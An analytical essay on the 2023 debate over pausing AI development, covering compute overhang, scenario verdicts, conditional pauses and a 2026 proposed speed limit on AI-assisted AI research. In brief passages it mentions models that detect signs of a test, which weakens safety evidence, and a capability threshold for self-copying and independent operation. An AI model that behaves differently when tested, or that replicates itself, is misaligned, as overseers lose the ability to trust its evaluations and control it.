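In the debate, Belrose argued that a pause would create a large compute overhang. Most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware research, and she expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She feared a sudden jump in capability if governments lifted a pause all at once, because labs could use the better hardware immediately. She did not think phasing out the pause gradually would fully solve the problem, and she doubted that politicians would manage it.

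Belrose's 16-fold gain over ten years is small compared with the labs' recent growth. Their training compute has been growing roughly fivefold each year, a pace that would produce the same gain in 1.7 years. A larger burst would also require labs to spend much more. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, assumed that they would. He imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, an equal gain from algorithms, and budgets that doubled every year, for a combined factor of about 32,000. Better chips account for a factor of 64 in his estimate, but would contribute a factor of 2.3 on Belrose's trend.

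The essay argues that a pause would also reduce demand for everything that drives AI progress, so companies would invest less in chips and research, and fewer people would enter the field. It adds that the burst of progress after a pause would leave safety researchers less time only if it were much shorter than the final stretch would have been without a pause. To expect that loss, someone who already thinks the final stretch will last about two years must believe labs could use up the overhang within months. Commenters replied that any realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, so demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing, as would research on algorithms. Their objection seems right for a narrow cap, but the essay's argument is stronger for a broad halt.

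Stein-Perlman doubted that any good historical parallel existed. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, his colleague Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catch-up thanks to better inputs. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963 to 1965, but the record did not quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stalled again. Following a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the article also mentions the United States navy between the wars as a possible case, but no other great power's navy showed the pattern.

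Heninger gives several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and when biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, strict guidelines replaced it. Investors and talented people leave a field under a ban. AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips, so pausing it would slow progress in chips, whereas racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines. A commenter on AI Impacts answered that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which will get cheaper with or without a pause.

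The study is better evidence about politics than about engineering. It shows that a complete ban followed by a complete reversal is rare, which makes Stein-Perlman's second condition less likely to hold. Because such reversals are rare, the study also contains very few cases that could test the first condition.

Physical limits on scaling are tighter than in 2023, when the compute for a leading training run cost about $40 million and a large technology company could easily have paid for ten times as much. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power now adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about six months. Spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires very large data centres and power plants, which take two to three years to build, and spending $300 billion requires new chip factories,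 which take four to five years. OpenAI already had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and a lab of that size could not scale up 250-fold in a year, however much it spent.

But a lab coming out of a pause could use computing capacity built during it. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, largely to serve customers, and a cap on training runs would leave most of that demand in place. At that rate, capacity would grow about elevenfold over a two-year cap. Labs could then move part of it to training, though they would have to take the chips from paying customers, since demand already exceeds supply. Training runs therefore look able to grow several-fold within months, but not enough to make up fully for a long pause.

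If catch-up is weak, the lost lead is the larger drawback, and how much lead is lost depends on what the followers do during the pause. In the 12-month example, the rival continues at full speed. But a Chinese rival that learns much of what it knows from American models would slow down too, so the pause would use up less of the lead.

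## Seven scenarios and the replies of other debaters

In the second half of his post, Stein-Perlman gives a one-word verdict on each of seven scenarios. He assigns no scores, so the table groups his reasons under the four variables.

| Scenario | Verdict | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform slowing of all dangerous AI, as if by magic | Great | Total time, crunch time | Almost nothing |
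| One cautious leading lab slows alone now | Bad | Total time, slightly | Lab safety; crunch time, because the lab can no longer slow down later |
| All leading labs slow together in crunch time | Great | Total time, crunch time | Nothing he mentions |
| All leading labs slow together now | Bad | Total time | Crunch time, because the labs spend their lead early; lab safety, if others overtake them |
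| Strong global treaty | Great | Total time, lab safety | If it collapses, progress is faster and involves more labs in more countries |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Lab safety within its reach | If foreign labs take over the frontier, lab safety and coordination |
| US moratorium now | Bad | Total time | Crunch time, lab safety, coordination |

He imagines both the treaty and the regulation mainly as oversight of large training runs. Governments would cap training compute, or test models during training and stop any run that failed until the lab could ensure the model was safe.

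In crunch time, Stein-Perlman writes, the leading labs would ideally wait until further delay is as risky as deployment, and then deploy. The earlier calculation about waiting a year made the same comparison, but here waiting also risks letting a less careful lab deploy first. The closer that lab is to deploying, the sooner the others should stop waiting.

### Slowing now or slowing later

The two scenarios in which all the leading labs slow down together differ only in their timing. If these labs are 12 months ahead of everyone else and use up that lead now, they cannot slow down again later without being overtaken, after which their safety practices would no longer matter. On the invented scale used earlier, where an early month counts as one unit and a month of crunch time as five, they get 12 units by slowing down now and 60 by waiting until crunch time.

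Saving the lead makes sense only if the lead lasts. Stein-Perlman says in a footnote that present leads matter only if labs keep them and dangerous AI is close enough that today's leaders will still be ahead in crunch time. The three labs he named in 2023 are still ahead, so he has been right so far.

The verdict leaves out his own point that one agreement may make the next one easier. Suppose the labs can use their lead in crunch time only by agreement, and have a 30 per cent chance of reaching one. Saving all 12 months is worth 18 units on average. If they slow for three months now, they gain 3 units and keep nine months, worth 45 units if they later agree. Slowing early is better if it raises the chance of a later agreement above one in three. But if that chance was already 80 per cent, slowing early would only break even if it made a later agreement certain. "Bad" therefore seems right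 if labs are likely to cooperate when danger is near, but doubtful otherwise.

The case against one lab slowing alone is stronger, since the lab gives up its influence for a slight delay. But staying in front has a drawback too, because followers learn from the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that a leading company can do more to move its competitors towards good practice but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards fall far short.

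### Regulation or a moratorium

Stein-Perlman calls strong American regulation good and an American moratorium bad, although either could let labs beyond its reach take over the frontier. He concedes that regulation might slow American labs enough for this to happen, and that it would then probably do more harm than good. He makes the same objection to a long moratorium, but treats the loss of the frontier as certain. His strong regulation may include a cap on training compute, and a low enough cap would amount to a moratorium.

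The main difference is how fast American labs lose their lead. Suppose foreign labs are eight months behind and continue at full speed, while a rule holds American progress to a fraction *f* of its normal speed. The foreign labs catch up after 8 / (1 − *f*) months:

| American progress under the rule | Time until foreign labs catch up |
|---|---|
| None (moratorium) | 8 months |
| Half speed | 16 months |
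| Three-quarters speed | 32 months |
| Nine-tenths speed | 80 months |

A light rule therefore keeps the frontier within American reach for years, and the verdict "good" holds if critical systems are built in that time. Stein-Perlman acknowledges in a footnote that foreign labs are more likely to take the lead if powerful AI is far off or if allies refuse to join.

A moratorium of a few months would end before foreign labs caught up, but Stein-Perlman objects that progress would be faster for a while afterwards, with more leading labs, some of them less safe. He makes an exception for a moratorium that leads into a strong policy regime. Manheim gave a reason why this exception matters in a comment under Rob Bensinger's contribution to the debate. Companies that are sure a pause will last six months will keep building infrastructure and preparing data. If they expect permanent oversight, they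 may hold back, because regulators might never let them train the models they are preparing for.

The two verdicts are consistent, but they depend more on how strict a rule is and how long it lasts than on whether lawmakers call it regulation or a moratorium. Regulation that halved the speed of American labs could do more damage than a three-month halt followed by good oversight.

### Conditional and surgical pauses

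The debaters rarely responded to one another. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander observed that most posted their manifestos and didn't engage further, and that the main exception was the discussion under Belrose's post. The anonymous researcher at a major lab, however, commented on every other contribution and agreed with Stein-Perlman's in a single sentence.

The researcher's own proposal was a conditional pause, which would begin when a model reached a set level of dangerous capability. For example, a lab might have to stop once its model could do 80 per cent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and operating independently, with 80 per cent reliability. The lab could continue only after showing that the associated risks would not arise. The researcher thought such a pause would probably last longer than an immediate one, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing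 to stop. It would also meet less resistance, since no lab would have to give up anything it was already doing. Regulators could set the threshold low to reduce the risk of stopping too late.

Such a pause would place the delay near critical systems, where Stein-Perlman wants it, without anyone having to forecast when crunch time starts. Manheim replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start work before the trigger. He had proposed a pause beginning in two years, but was willing to make it conditional. He thought a conditional pause might start sooner, because he expected models to set off the remaining alarms in under two years.

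The researcher did not expect the leading companies to game such a rule in the short term, because they seemed to care at least somewhat about safety. Since then, several have weakened their promises to stop at dangerous thresholds, which suggests that a conditional pause needs to be legally binding. A pause would also be harder to end than to start, because a lab can show that a model has a dangerous ability by having it perform the task, but evidence that the model is safe is weaker when it detects signs of a test.

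Alexander incorporated Stein-Perlman's points into what he called a "surgical pause", in which labs stop just before dangerous AI arrives and wait for as long as their lead allows. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last 1.9999 years. In theory, a single leading lab could do this without any agreement. He acknowledged that people might not know when dangerous AI was about to arrive or how large the lead was, and said supporters advised being very conservative about both.

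Uncertainty about the lead shortens the pause considerably. If a pause is a month too short, researchers lose a month of safety work, but if it is a month too long, a rival takes the lead. Labs that are determined to stay ahead, and know only that their lead is between four and twelve months, can plan to pause for only four. The leading American labs are now so close to one another that none could carry out a surgical pause alone.

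### What partial success leads to

Manheim opened the debate by arguing, in *What's in a Pause?* (2023), that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little if the policy has no details. His later objection, that Stein-Perlman's end states ignore the process of negotiation, applies to some scenarios more than others. Judging the end state first makes sense for magical uniform slowing, but less sense for a moratorium, whose value depends largely on what comes next.

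Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has since described a way to take that next step, though he was not replying to Stein-Perlman. On a 2026 Lawfare podcast, he recommended testing any plan by working through how it would unfold, and said that plans often fail this test.

Colbourn thought that a moratorium would probably do good because a treaty could build on the precedent. Stein-Perlman agreed that American policy can lead to international law and that this should count in a moratorium's favor, but he did not change his verdict. This effect could matter a lot. A moratorium with a one-in-ten chance of producing a treaty that would not otherwise exist would be worth trying if the treaty did more than nine times as much good as a failed moratorium did harm. That ratio is plausible, since Stein-Perlman thinks a strong treaty would more or less eliminate the risk from AI.

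Stein-Perlman had already argued about partial success a month before the debate, in a reply to *Am I taking crazy pills?* (Kyriacos, 2023), which asked why effective altruists were not campaigning for an indefinite pause. He replied that most of them would press a magic button to slow dangerous AI, but that moderate success in the real world would probably do harm. He meant a slowdown that was not global, ended too early, was easy to evade or mainly held back the cautious or leading labs.

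Kyriacos objected that this seemed to demand a perfect strategy or none, and said that a partial success could show campaigners what to scale up. He also worried less about rivals catching up, since he thought the leading labs were far ahead and expected powerful AI in about ten years. He guessed that Stein-Perlman would agree if he also expected it that soon. Stein-Perlman already put the chance of human-level AI within nine years at 50 per cent, but he thought the labs' lead was small.

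He conceded a little on partial success, answering "Yeah, maybe, depending". He welcomed early wins that would support lasting policies, such as tests during training runs and global monitoring of compute, but feared that most successes of a pause campaign would not do so. He later judged regulation and a moratorium on the same basis.

Even people who wanted everyone to stop often doubted partial measures. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause, and the pause would cover the production of more AI hardware. He was less sure that a partial pause would be good.

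### Pauses that leak and pauses that never end

Belrose distinguished an ideal pause, imposed by magic, from the pause existing governments would most likely adopt. She expected a real pause to leave out important countries, because each would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. Illegal labs would then train models on foreign computers, the least cautious researchers would join companies elsewhere, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily while their rivals paused.

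Two of Stein-Perlman's three "great" scenarios, the magical slowdown and the strong global treaty, are ideal in Belrose's sense. The American moratorium is much closer to the pause she expected, and he calls it bad too. So they agree about a policy that governments might actually adopt, but Belrose also rejected a working global pause because she thought enforcing it would create too much risk of permanent tyranny.

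Manheim complained that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause that nobody in the debate supported, when he wanted a stopgap until stronger international rules were in place. She asked what would happen if those rules never came. By Stein-Perlman's account, the stopgap would then be a short moratorium with nothing to follow it, which would be harmful. Alexander reported that Belrose thought most treaties like this fail, while Manheim thought most do some good and none had led to tyranny. Manheim cited the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.

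Barnett feared that a pause might last too long. He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause might also become permanent if companies had to prove their systems safe, since he doubted that anyone could do so even in decades. He also thought enforcement would get harder. Even if a ban made computing hardware about ten times as expensive, he calculated, a decade of ordinary progress might bring the price back down. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

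Stein-Perlman answered that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, and that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept it. But if Barnett is right about enforcement, this means a long pause would probably collapse and racing could suddenly resume, which is the one drawback Stein-Perlman gives for a treaty.

He also told Barnett that campaigning for an indefinite pause did more good than harm, though he was agnostic about what campaigners should ask for. This is hard to reconcile with his view in August that most of the ways a pause campaign could succeed would not help in the long run. The two views are consistent if campaigning for an indefinite pause tended to produce lasting oversight, but he did not argue that it would.

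### If it hardly matters who builds it

The verdicts on one lab slowing alone, all leading labs slowing now and the American moratorium all depend on safer labs having a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. Bensinger (2023) rejects this in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, saying he does not think the future would be any better if the most responsible organisations built AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) before the least responsible ones did.

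Bensinger conceded that a responsible lab might avoid destroying the world itself. But he thought no lab could safely use its AI to stop others from building dangerous systems (a "pivotal act" in Stein-Perlman's terms), so a responsible lab would help no more than if it had shut down.

To illustrate with invented figures, if a careful lab had a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless one 60 per cent, letting the careless lab take over would be a disaster. If the chances were 95 and 97 per cent, it would hardly matter which lab led, and a few more years to arrange a global ban would matter far more. Bensinger therefore thought that the industry's leaders suspending work now would be very positive, while Stein-Perlman calls it bad. The anonymous researcher strongly disagreed with the premise, and therefore with Bensinger's indifference to which lab gets there first.

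In the comments, Manheim and Bensinger also argued about whether more time overall is worth having less of it for development. Manheim imagined that dangerous AI was three years away, and that a two-year pause would leave only 18 months of development afterwards, for a total of three and a half years. He thought it reasonable to prefer, say, a 50 per cent chance of controlling AI with three steady years to a 10 per cent chance after the pause. Bensinger saw no prospect of solving alignment on either timeline, so he preferred the extra six months, during which governments might step in. Manheim doubted they would, because slower progress would also produce less of the evidence that might persuade them to act.

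### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

By 2026, the heads of leading labs were calling for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably. But Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

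In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development. The speed limit would require a lab to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Stein-Perlman's post predates this proposal by three years, and he did not apply his variables to it as is done below.

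The wait would delay the lab by much less than the length of the wait, because the lab could continue its research with the older model. Suppose that research runs at 1.7 times its normal speed with the old model and 2.5 times with the new one. In a 90-day wait, the lab makes 153 days' worth of normal progress instead of 225. Making up the difference with the new model would take about 29 days, so that is the delay. A 60-day wait would delay the lab by about 19 days. But if the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would delay the lab by 81 days.

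The rule would therefore slow labs most when AI was speeding up research the most, which is probably when critical systems are near. This is its best feature by Stein-Perlman's standards, because it would lengthen crunch time without anyone having to declare that crunch time had begun. A lab could also use the wait to examine that particular model and make it safer, although the value of the examination would depend on the quality of the tests.

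A law would bind careful and careless American labs alike, so none of them would lose ground to another by waiting. Anthropic's voluntary version shows how much harder it is to act alone. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait sets progress back by less than five days. Stein-Perlman's objection was that a cautious lab slowing alone would make itself irrelevant. This delay is too short to do that to Anthropic, but it also gains very little time.

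Enforcement would be difficult because the rule concerns what labs do with their models internally. The evaluators inside the labs would have to check compliance, and lawmakers would have to define how much stronger a model must be to trigger a wait. Otherwise a lab could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

Foreign labs would not have to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. On the figures above, American labs could wait 90 days about eight times before using up an eight-month lead, or more if Chinese progress slowed along with theirs. If each new model brought a much larger acceleration, they could wait only about three times.
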